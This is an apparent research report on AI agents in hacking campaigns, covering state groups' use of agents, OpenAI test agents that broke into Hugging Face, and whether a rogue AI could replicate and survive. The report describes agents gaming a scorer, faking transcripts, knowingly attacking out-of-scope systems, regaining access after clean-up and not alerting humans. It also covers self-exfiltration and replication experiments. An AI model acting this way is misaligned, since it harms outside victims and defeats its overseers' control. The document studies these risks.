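Each of these explanations gives a different reason for human involvement, so we can't infer from the pattern that agents could work without people abroad but needed them in China. The operators may simply have worked where it suited them.

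### Checking false claims

GTG-1002's operators had to check Claude's work because it reported successes that hadn't happened. Later attackers handed more of this checking to software and other agents. One of GTG-50020's workflows retested each finding to check that the access worked before adding it to a report. The ShinyHunters affiliates tested stolen keys and logins automatically before using or selling them. The French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political organisations had subagents vet findings from different AI models.

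Trying a login again reliably catches an invented password. Asking another model to check the password is less reliable, because two models can make the same mistake.

False claims were still a problem in late 2026. On 21 October, official patches came out for two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Help Net Security reports that hundreds of supposed exploits then appeared online that didn't work, and the security community had to check each one. Attackers can check an exploit more easily, by running it against a victim. A failed attempt may alert the victim, but the attackers don't need an expert to tell them that it failed.

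No such test exists for a claim about what a document means. If an agent reports that it has found the smallest quota the ministry would accept, the number may be the ministry's real minimum or an opening position the minister has since abandoned. Someone who follows the negotiations has to judge which it is.

### Deciding what to take and using it

Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that, in the operations it had investigated, people still reviewed which data to steal. But attackers can skip much of that review by taking everything. GTG-20006 exported whole mailboxes and had AI sort the contents afterwards. Its system for stealing cloud email took records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute.

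The group also linked its own devices to victims' WhatsApp accounts and exported conversations in Russian and Ukrainian. A person can set a rule to select conversations by language once and leave software to apply it. But taking more data than necessary creates more traffic for defenders to notice, which is one reason a careful operator might still want to choose what to take.

The attackers also had to put the stolen data to use. GTG-20006 combined guest records from hotel systems with data from the guests' devices to focus its later attacks, especially on people connected with Ukraine. AI could have helped match the records, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did. The South Korean bank thief used Claude to help him find Telegram groups that trade in stolen data, but the goal of making money was his own.

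The last step in espionage is using the intelligence, which usually happens outside the hackers' network. An agent can summarise a stolen fisheries memo, but it doesn't take part in the fisheries talks. The people who do have resources the agent lacks, including the authority to act on the memo and knowledge of what else is going on. The published reports on these campaigns don't cover what any government did with the material.

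### Which roles shrank

The table gives the most likely reason for each role and how the role changed between September 2025 and November 2026.

| Role | Campaigns | Likely reason | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting aims and targets | GTG-1002, Vapor Panda, GTG-20006 | Resources, partly choice | People still set the aims, but agents find more of the targets |
| Building and repairing the framework | GTG-1002, GTG-20006, GTG-10007 | Ability, partly resources | Building takes much less work; people still make repairs |
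| Supplying access or data | Vapor Panda in Greece, the attacks on schools and universities | Resources in Greece, unclear for the schools | Little change for private material |
| Approving escalation | GTG-1002, Vapor Panda, the Thai finance ministry | Mostly choice | Some operators dropped it |
| Checking false claims | GTG-1002, GTG-50020 | Ability | Shrank where software can run a test |
| Deciding what to take | GTG-1002, GTG-20006 | Choice and resources | Shrank where attackers took data in bulk |
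| Using the intelligence | GTG-20006, GTG-10007 | Resources | No public sign of change |

These are comparisons between different groups, and nobody has published a study of one group's habits over the whole period. GTG-1002 is also the only state campaign from 2025 for which we know much about the division of labour between humans and AI.

The evidence that attackers need less human work is strongest for building the framework, since a group that once needed its own programmers can now download ARTEX for free. The evidence is weaker for approvals. In GTG-1002's two timed examples, a person spent between seven and 30 minutes in total on a break-in and a database theft. A single Vapor Panda operator would have had a similar amount of time, about 26 minutes, for each organisation. Vapor Panda attacked many more targets, but we can't tell from these figures whether each one took less human time.

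Most of the human roles that changed least depended on resources that agents lacked. Better models had made agents more capable by late 2026, but the agents still needed people to give them access to a government's archive and tell them what that government wanted to know.

### Was there an operation without people?

Google's view of how far attackers had automated their work changed quickly during 2026. In May, it described an attacker who had used AI to help find a flaw and write the code to exploit it. In September, Google said in *From Prompting to Autonomy* that it "has not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets. In November, it announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived".

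The new evidence was exploit_agent, the framework for turning patches into attacks that was on an exposed server. It used several language models, some run locally and others run by outside providers. It did every step without human help, from comparing the code before and after a patch to running an exploit against a target.

Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age that this was the first time Google had identified an attacker automating all three steps of finding a flaw, writing the exploit and using it to get into organisations. In the fisheries case, that automation would cover finding the flaw in the remote-access server and using it to get in, but not searching for passwords, moving to the mail server or stealing the mailbox.

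The server held scripts for some later stages, including exploring a network, guessing passwords and installing web shells. It even had scripts for removing other attackers' web shells. But Google's claim about working without a person covers discovery and exploitation, and the coverage doesn't report that agents ran the later scripts unaided.

The framework's task was also easier than finding a new flaw, because a patch shows roughly where the old one was. The resulting attack works only on organisations that haven't installed the patch. The server contained data stolen from victims, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google didn't explicitly establish that one of the framework's own exploits was used to steal it. Google also didn't say how many organisations were affected. We know that the framework could launch attacks by itself, but not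 how often they worked.

People still had roles in this operation. Somebody supplied the API keys for the models, and a comment in Russian labelled them as for an "exploit_agent pilot", which suggests a trial. The operator apparently preferred French sites, and he may have instructed the agents to target them or made that choice separately.

Google doesn't link exploit_agent to a state. Free Press Journal separately mentions the Chinese, Iranian and North Korean activity in the same report, as espionage, social engineering and job scams. So the case shows that agents can do part of an intrusion unaided, but not that a state group has let them do so.

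Exploit_agent may not have been the first operation of its kind. In September, Anthropic described a system in which GTG-50020's agents looked for flaws in a target's web applications and exploited them on live systems without supervision. The agent that Unit 42 found had also chosen targets and started attacks by itself, though without success. Google's September statement covered only what Google had seen and depended on what Google counted as a "fully autonomous pipeline".

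TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* describes the same few steps, but someone who read only the headline might think AI had carried out a whole intrusion.

The November announcement seems to contradict Google analyst Rohit Nambiar, who had told iTnews that there was "no evidence" that hacking with the "human out of the loop" was here yet. Both can be true if Nambiar meant a complete operation, because Google reported automation of only one part. He also spoke before Google published its findings on exploit_agent. The statements are hard to compare because Google also described exploit_agent as working "without a human in the loop".

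Nambiar called the attackers "unsophisticated skids", slang for people who run tools they don't understand. The summary at the top of the iTnews article applies the phrase to Vapor Panda, but according to the body of the article, he was talking about the activity in Google's report. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike described Vapor Panda as already sophisticated before it used AI, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Vapor Panda's operator still told the agents which passwords to get and which machines to look for.

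## What have AI agents done in intrusions that no one ordered?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents run by OpenAI took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test on its own machines, and they attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might hold clues to how the test was scored. In the state campaigns, people chose at least the kind of target, so this case is better evidence of what agents do when nobody has chosen a target for them.

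It is also unusually well documented. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and three outside investigators published their own. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

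Their evidence has weaknesses too. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. Sol was one of the two models that took part in the attack. It made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report.

### The test and the message board

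The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to get into the program and bring back a "flag", a string of characters that proves it succeeded. The instructions said no other route would count. OpenAI started large runs on 7 July with tens of thousands of agents, some of which had big enough budgets to work for days. About 95 percent of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on Sol, a publicly available model, with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off.

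Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent can't be solved in the intended way, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but they all got software from the same internal store. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that it could create folders in the store and that other agents could read the folders' names. It asked for help in a folder name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to OpenAI, 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that its models had never solved.

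Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Submitting these flags would have earned them a perfect score, but they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would go through their transcripts and disqualify anyone who hadn't used the intended flaw. They spent the next few days trying to fool this scorer, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

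The agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, alter their own transcripts and interfere with the scoring. One agent with a large budget handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents it chose often passed work on to others. The agents developed rules for shared tools that let an agent call for a "hold" or a "veto". Some ran experiments that risked their own tasks to get information for the others.

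At least 96 of the transcripts contain entries that agents faked, mostly as small, obvious trials. The agents were trying to fool the imagined scorer, and the investigators found little sign of attempts to deceive people at OpenAI. The faking still matters for evidence about AI intrusions generally, because investigators usually treat a developer's logs as the most reliable record of what an agent did.

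### The attack on Hugging Face

On 9 July, the agent that had started the board found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face with records of another model's attempts at a similar test. It asked whether anyone had a login. The next morning, another agent found 14 working sets of user credentials that someone had left in a public dataset, and posted them to the board.

Early on 11 July, the same agent uploaded a doctored dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers leak secrets, including credentials for the company's live systems. Hundreds of agents stopped other work and joined in. That afternoon, one of them ran its own commands on a server for the first time. Less than 13 hours later, according to OpenAI, the agents had administrator access across several groups of machines.

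By 13 July, they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for the company's internal network and messaging system. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, 44 percent of them on 11 July.

The damage to customers seems to have been small. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the agents accessed the content of only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with this test or a similar one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

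### What the agents were after

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. They had Sol classify the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, with several motives possible per agent. Sol classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 as trying to help their peers. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 percent and finding solutions or attempts for about 30 percent.

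The investigators' reading fits the rest of the evidence better. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution, and they could calculate the flags themselves. But the investigators didn't check Sol's classifications closely. The motives are hard to separate, because another agent's attempt might also show how the scorer had treated it. Many agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful.

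Fooling the scorer would have been more useful than stealing a solution because it would have helped with every task, but the agents never found a way to do it. They succeeded only in getting into Hugging Face and taking data, although OpenAI writes that they "successfully completed" their objectives.

The transcripts contradict an early article in Fortune (2026), which said that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent wrote that the user had authorised attacks only on the target server, not on Hugging Face. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

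A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and refused to join. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner from a hijacked account, and another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. None of the agents alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that had considered it.

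### How the attack ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that Sol's analysis had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. The cause is unknown. The agents hadn't been discussing a shared deadline, so Wijk and colleagues suspect that something outside the agents' control shut them down.

The others continued until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. One agent thought the error it received meant the service was overloaded, and decided to wait. Another told the board that its credential no longer worked. OpenAI says the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day.

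When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were involved. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm because agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and responders began stopping the test that day. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were investigating the same intruder. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model.

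So the victim ended the attack, and the developer stopped the agents about a week later. If the company had been slower to notice, the agents might have had most of that week to continue the attack, though many of the most active ones had already stopped.

### Did the agents try to keep their access?

While the attack was under way, the agents planted a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds, and they connected an outside machine to the company's internal network. Neither report describes a serious attempt by the agents to get back in after they were locked out.

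Inside OpenAI, agents regained access several times. In late June, agents in an earlier run had made themselves administrators of the software store and created persistent accounts. On 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the store and closed the route the agents had used. The rebuild also wiped an earlier message board. On 8 July, agents in a new run reached the internet through a different flaw and set up a new board. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found a stolen key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

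This goes further than the public evidence from the state campaigns, where nobody has described agents recovering from a clean-up without human help. But OpenAI kept starting new runs, each with new agents, so this wasn't one group of agents defending its position. The new agents faced the same obstacles, often used the same model, and sometimes found what earlier agents had left behind. An intruder in the fisheries ministry would get replacements only if the group behind it sent them.

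### Other developers' tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. Such a test can connect an agent to real machines that the agent mistakes for part of the exercise. The agent then roughly follows its instructions but attacks the wrong victim. This kind of mistake can't explain the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents in that case wrote that the company was out of bounds.

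The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 percent. An unsanctioned action isn't necessarily a break-in, so this isn't an attack rate. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described an incident involving the institute as separate from the one at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards in incidents with other companies' agents as well as OpenAI's.

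We can make a rough comparison with the institute's figure. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5 percent of the agents in OpenAI's runs attacked Hugging Face. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. Coming across the other agents seems to have made them much more likely to join the attack. Part of the gap is due to selection, because agents usually found the board while already looking for a way to cheat.

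### Ordered and unordered intrusions compared

The table compares the attack with the two state campaigns for which the division of labour is best known.

| | Hugging Face attack | GTG-1002 | Vapor Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the target | The agents | People | People |
| Purpose | Passing a test by fooling its scorer | Espionage | Espionage |
| Known duration | About four days | Up to about three and a half weeks | At least 11 days |
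| Computing for the model | OpenAI's own | Anthropic's, through the group's accounts | Unclear, possibly the group's own |
| Attempts to keep access | A control program and a link to the internal network | A back door, then a handover to other teams | A back door in at least nine organisations |
| What stopped it | Many agents stopped for unknown reasons, then the victim locked out the rest | Anthropic closed the accounts | No end reported |

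The agents at OpenAI did several jobs that people had done in the state campaigns. Vapor Panda's operator gave his agent old keys to a Greek mail server, whereas these agents found credentials themselves. GTG-1002's programmers wrote software to divide up the work and store its results, and OpenAI's agents made a crude version of this out of folder names. They also approved or vetoed one another's riskier steps. (One agent allowed its peers only about 40 seconds to object before it went ahead.)

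They did this with hundreds of agents, compared with the eight that worked in parallel in the Taiwan intrusion, but they weren't especially fast. They took about 30 hours to get from the first working credentials to running a command on one of Hugging Face's servers, while GTG-1002's agents could scan a target and get into it in one to four hours. The comparison is unfair in some ways, since Hugging Face may have been a harder target and the agents weren't all working on it at first.

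The agents also had an easier choice of victim than a spy does. They were looking for information about a particular test, and Hugging Face is an obvious place to find AI datasets. They didn't have to weigh one government's secrets against another's or decide when a break-in would be worth the diplomatic risk, and they didn't have to find or pay for a model to run on. They relayed their traffic through a hijacked machine that another company was renting, but the models stayed on OpenAI's computers.

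The attack provides better evidence of adaptation than most of the state campaigns do. The agents looked for other routes when Hugging Face rejected their requests as coming from bots, and they switched approaches when one failed. Outsiders could follow this in the transcripts.

### Testing errors or unsafe aims?

OpenAI calls the incident "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" and attributes it to a combination of three unusual conditions: impossible tasks, a model that rarely gave up, and messages from other agents that drew it away from its task. OpenAI never meant to release the research model and had removed safeguards to measure what its models could do. It later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products, and the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

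Others have also treated the Hugging Face breach as a kind of accident. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, called it an "accidental cyberattack". Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction of the breach, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

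OpenAI's good intentions aren't really in dispute, but they don't explain why the agents acted as they did. The argument that the agents had unsafe aims starts from what they wrote. Nearly all the agents on the board recognised a limit and crossed it.

OpenAI's own findings also make the behaviour look less unusual. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating. One agent broke into the place where a hidden program was stored and submitted a copy as its answer. OpenAI found that cheating and probing of off-limits infrastructure had increased over training runs that contributed to the research model. In May, an agent in training had already used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warning signs.

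The hundredfold reduction is encouraging, but it comes from preliminary experiments by the company that makes the product. It may also not be enough when so many agents are running. If it carried over directly to the July attack, there would have been seven attackers instead of 700. Starting the message board took only one agent, as did finding the credentials, but seven agents might never have found one another.

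Schneier, a security expert, focuses more on who is responsible than on the agents' motives. He asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the main US law against hacking, and how the case differs from the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped in 1988 and disabled many of the computers then on the internet. He also writes that the attack would have been "an international crisis" if the model had been Chinese.

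The two explanations are compatible. The faulty test gave the agents a reason to cheat, and training had made them willing to attack outsiders to do it. Fixing the test leaves that willingness in place. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make sure every task in a training run this large can be solved as intended, so agents will probably be given impossible tasks again.

"Unsafe aims" can also overstate what the agents wanted. Most of what they wrote was about passing the test, and they valued credentials and computers mainly as means to that end. They resemble the agent in the fisheries example that breaks into a neighbouring ministry to reach the mail server it was told to search. But wanting to pass doesn't explain why some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the others. One agreed to end its run early for an experiment while it still had a very large budget, though it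 already thought its chances were close to zero. OpenAI thinks the agents came to seek each other out because they had done better in training by working together. Nobody has yet shown how far that habit extends beyond tests.

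## Could an AI run such a campaign without a state behind it?

Nobody has published evidence of an AI system running an intrusion campaign for its own purposes. AI agents have done most of the jobs such a campaign involves, but separately, and usually on people's instructions, against weak defences or on computers that somebody else paid for. A rogue AI would have to do all of these jobs together while people tried to shut it down. Getting and keeping computing power would probably be the hardest part.

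### The argument

The case for thinking that an AI could do this goes as follows:

1. Hacking groups have shown that intruders can break into defended networks, adapt to the defenders and stay for months.
2. AI agents now do most of the tactical work in some groups' intrusions.
3. An agent could automate or obtain whatever people still supply.
4. Therefore, a rogue AI could operate as a hacking group does.

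State hacking groups can keep operating for a long time. The Chinese group that attacked Vietnamese infrastructure, for example, kept going for about nine months. But the organisation often outlasts its access to any one network. If the fisheries ministry finds and removes the intruders, their government keeps paying their salaries, and they can try again next year with new tools. An AI with no sponsor would have to keep itself running after a failure without that support.

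The claim about tactical work holds for the best-documented campaigns, although nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the exact share. But an agent that does nearly all of an intrusion still can't run it alone if it can't do the rest.

The claim that agents can automate or obtain the rest is the weakest of the three premises. It covers several very different things, and the evidence for each comes from a different agent in a different situation. An agent with a hypothetical 80 percent chance of managing each of six things would manage all six only 26 percent of the time if the chances were independent. The chances probably aren't independent, since a better model would tend to be better at all six, but separate successes are still weaker evidence than they seem that one agent could manage everything.

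Also, the conclusion is only that a rogue AI *could* operate this way. Whether one would try depends on its aims, which the premises don't cover.

### What a state supplies

| What a state supplies | Would a rogue AI need it? | Has any agent obtained it? |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Yes, but not a government's | OpenAI's agents chose Hugging Face themselves, in order to pass a test that people had set |
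| Money | Only for things it can't steal | No published case of an agent raising money for its own purposes |
| Computing | Always | In tests, and in the campaign Amazon described, on people's instructions |
| Intelligence from other sources | For some targets | Only leaked or exposed material |
| Legal shelter | Not for itself, but its machines have to stay switched on | No |
| A use for the results | Yes, but it could use stolen computing directly | Partly, when agents ran on the keys they had stolen |

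A rogue AI would have little interest in secrets such as the smallest quota a fisheries ministry would accept. It might not want the ministry's machines either, since a mail server rarely has the GPUs that a large model needs. If it wanted computing power, money or credentials, it could take them from almost anyone, so it could pick the least protected victims. In this respect, its job would be easier than that of a state hacking group that needs one particular memo, and its campaign would look more like a criminal's.

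An AI without a state behind it would still need computing power throughout the campaign. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group Palisade, gives rental prices for the GPUs needed to run the models it tested. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, runs on a single A100, which costs $1 to $2 an hour, so running a copy non-stop for 30 days would cost $720 to $1,440. A larger model needs a pair of more powerful GPUs, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour, or $3,600 to $5,760 for the month.

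These are small sums for a criminal, and an agent that could steal money could probably raise them. Finding a provider that will take the money may be harder. Large cloud companies check their customers' identities, and in RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, agents could set up rented machines but failed the identity checks. Some smaller marketplaces accept cryptocurrency and ask for less identification, but they have fewer machines. An agent could instead hijack somebody's GPUs, but it would lose them whenever the owner noticed.

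State groups also have private archives, such as the one that probably held the old keys Vapor Panda's operator gave his agent. An AI without one would have to rely on what people have left exposed, as OpenAI's agents did. That may be enough for an attacker that doesn't care whom it attacks.

Governments protect their hackers from arrest. A rogue AI can't be arrested, but police can seize the machines it runs on, and a cloud company can switch them off without a trial. Running copies in several countries would slow this down, because each country's authorities can act only against the machines they can reach. A corrupt official might also agree to protect a data centre for a share of the profits, but the AI would first have to negotiate the deal, and no agent has done anything like that.

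### How an AI could end up without a sponsor

Published threat models differ mainly in where the rogue AI starts. According to Air and colleagues, METR's 2024 rogue replication threat model treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. To become such a threat, an agent would need a copy of its model running where its developer or operator couldn't switch it off. It would then have to get more computing power, make further copies and replace any that people shut down.

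This scenario assumes that the agent can get its model's weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. That is easy for an open-weight model. In a few of Palisade's tests, the agent worked out that the weights were on Hugging Face and downloaded them instead of copying them from the machine it was on. The best commercial models are much harder to copy because their developers keep the weights on their own servers. An agent would have to steal the files and then find enough hardware to run them.

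The scenario also assumes that copies of the AI can get resources faster than people take them away. Although online crime is hard to stop, governments could probably prevent a rogue AI from renting a whole data centre. They probably couldn't stop it from renting a few machines with eight GPUs each, because thousands of legitimate firms rent the same machines. Restricting the AI to a few machines would limit how dangerous it became, but might not get rid of it.

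Some people also doubt that replication is the right ability to worry about. Many people can rent a server and copy files onto it, whereas doing serious harm takes rarer skills. On this view, a model that can't replicate probably isn't very dangerous, but a model that can replicate may not be very dangerous either. AI developers have given replication less weight in their rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic no longer includes it among the abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't hold up a model's release. These policy decisions don't show that the models can't replicate, though.

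A rogue AI could also start inside the company that made it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of this risk, covering agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Such an agent already has a model, fast machines and paid-for electricity, so it can skip the most difficult steps in the replication scenario. But its developer can turn it off as soon as someone there notices a problem. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI took about a week to notice that something was wrong. That attack came less than four months after METR's assessment period ended on 16 March.

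*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, treats the Hugging Face attack as the first of its "indications", meaning documented evidence that a worrying pattern is occurring in practice. IST grades loss of control from Level 0, where AI systems operate normally, to Level 5, where the mechanisms for controlling them are fundamentally compromised. In two exercises IST ran in 2025, participants dealt with an imagined loss of control at an AI developer. The exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

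A state could also build the system and then lose control of it. Air and colleagues think state-aligned groups have reasons to release AI worms, which are programs that spread copies of themselves and use a model to decide how. One reason is to keep access to networks while defenders try to clean them up. But a worm that is good at surviving defenders' attempts to remove it could also survive its owner's attempts to shut it down. Stuxnet, a worm built to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme, spread to computers in several other countries, even though it contained no AI and could only follow programmed rules.

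An AI worm could misread its instructions or be hijacked by a rival. If its operator then stopped paying for its computing, an early version might run out of it and stop. This route is important because the AI would start with many of the things in the table, including the stolen files and a list of targets, and would lose its sponsor only later.

### Simulated attacks on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, called a cyber range. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network, with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

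In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. The Anthropic model also completed "Cooling Tower", an industrial range that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

Ten attempts per model give only a rough estimate of how often each succeeds. Six successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 31 to 83 percent, and three with about 11 to 60 percent, so we can't be sure that the Anthropic model was better than GPT-5.5 on the company network. But both models clearly could take over a simulated network of this kind without a person choosing the steps.

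The ranges are also easier than real networks. The agent starts with a way into the network. There are no active defenders or defensive tools, and AISI doesn't penalise an agent for setting off alerts, even if it tries every password on every machine.

The attack is also short compared with a campaign. One person working full-time for the nine months the campaign in Vietnam lasted would put in about 1,500 hours, 75 times AISI's estimate for the range. The test ends when the agent controls the network, so it doesn't measure whether the agent could keep control.

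### Can agents copy themselves?

Air and colleagues told an AI agent on one computer to break into another, find the login details there, copy a model and its agent software across, and start the copy. They were testing the step that would most clearly free an AI from dependence on any one computer. They counted an attempt as successful if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Copied its own weights? | Successes | Success rate |
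|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Yes | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Yes | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 29 of 36 | 81% |

These rates exclude attempts that the model refused, and some models refused often. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 15 percent of its attempts and the larger Qwen model in 7 percent.

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of attempts, compared with 81 percent for the version released nine months later. Both Claude models installed a Qwen model rather than copying themselves, because Claude's weights were at Anthropic. A rogue Claude that did this would create an agent running on a different and probably weaker model, which might not share its aims.

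The experimenters also ran a chain of break-ins across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one prompt to a copy of Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine. It broke into a second machine and started a copy of itself there with the same prompt, and that copy attacked a third. The third new copy was running after two hours and 41 minutes, and the experimenters then stopped the test.

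In separate tests, the larger Qwen model succeeded 19 percent of the time on the first machine, 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third, where the flaws were different. If each copy had only one attempt, about one chain in 1,000 would get through all three. Real copies could try again, as long as nobody had noticed the failures.

Palisade also built a simulator that assumes an unlimited supply of such targets. In it, Opus 4.6 produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, which means the number doubled about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls the result an upper limit, and it is a very high one because each test machine had a single, fairly easy flaw, stored its login details where the agent could find them and had no defensive software. The agents were also given their target, so they never had to search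 for a machine with enough GPUs, which Air and colleagues think would be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

A simple calculation shows why that bottleneck matters. The number of copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one other before somebody removes it. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intruder. If a copy needs two days to find and take over another suitable machine, it makes five in that time, and the population grows quickly. If it needs 20 days, it makes half a copy on average, and the population dies out. (The two and 20 days are invented, since nobody has measured this on the open internet.)

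*You can't patch your way out of it* (Page, 2026) describes another experiment, in which a cheap AI worm spread between devices without human guidance. The worm made decisions that human hackers normally make, but not all experts thought this was a reason to panic.

### Would they try?

These experiments measured whether agents could copy themselves when told to. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no model try to copy itself unprompted in its tests, though success on its replication tasks rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

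Other researchers have got models to try to copy themselves by giving them a reason. In one experiment, Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials after training on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5 percent without that training. In another, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under pressure at work and had access to a cluster of machines.

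So models don't seem to try to spread by default, but some will if it serves another goal. The Hugging Face attack similarly grew out of an attempt to pass a test. An agent that needed to keep running to finish its task could come to seek computing power for the same reason. Air and colleagues expect the risk to grow as developers train agents to pursue longer tasks, because an agent is more likely to finish a long task if nobody turns it off.

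### Objections to the comparison

People who doubt that a rogue AI could last often point out that agents are noisy, and that one that attacked everything it saw would soon attract attention. A rogue AI could work more slowly, since it would have no deadline such as upcoming negotiations. But if it ran on hijacked machines, it could only slow down so far, because each copy would have to produce a replacement before the machine's owner found it. A state's agents can work slowly more easily because they run on machines that the state pays for.

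False claims would also do more damage without a person to catch them. Suppose an agent completes 32 steps 60 percent of the time. If failures were independent and any failure ended the attempt, its success rate would be 98.4 percent per step, and it would complete 320 steps only 0.6 percent of the time. The real figure could be much higher because agents can retry a step when they know it failed, but an agent that wrongly records a success has no reason to retry.

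An AI trying to spread would most need to test whether a stolen login works and whether a new copy of itself responds, and software can do both. Testing whether the defenders have noticed anything is harder. OpenAI's agents, with no person to correct them, spent days trying to fool a scorer that didn't exist, but they still broke into Hugging Face. A mistake that agents share can therefore waste a lot of their effort without making them harmless.

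All the reported campaigns had sponsors, and even OpenAI's agents ran at OpenAI's expense. This would be stronger evidence that an AI needs a sponsor if many capable agents had had the chance to operate alone and had failed. As far as anyone knows, few have had that chance, and models good enough to finish AISI's company range appeared only in 2026. We would expect to have seen no unsponsored campaigns so far if they were impossible, but also if they had only just become possible or if no agent had yet had a reason to start one.

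We also know only about the cases that somebody detected. A careful rogue AI might be missing from the record for the same reason that careful state groups are, but that isn't evidence that one exists. The lack of known cases is some evidence against a large population of rogue AIs, because it would need a lot of computing and the people paying for that would eventually notice. It is much weaker evidence against a few copies on badly monitored machines.

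### Could investigators tell?

Investigators have mostly attributed these campaigns using traces that people left, such as GTG-1002's lunch breaks and the Chinese instructions in other cases. A rogue AI would not work office hours, so an investigator might hope to recognise it by the lack of such traces.

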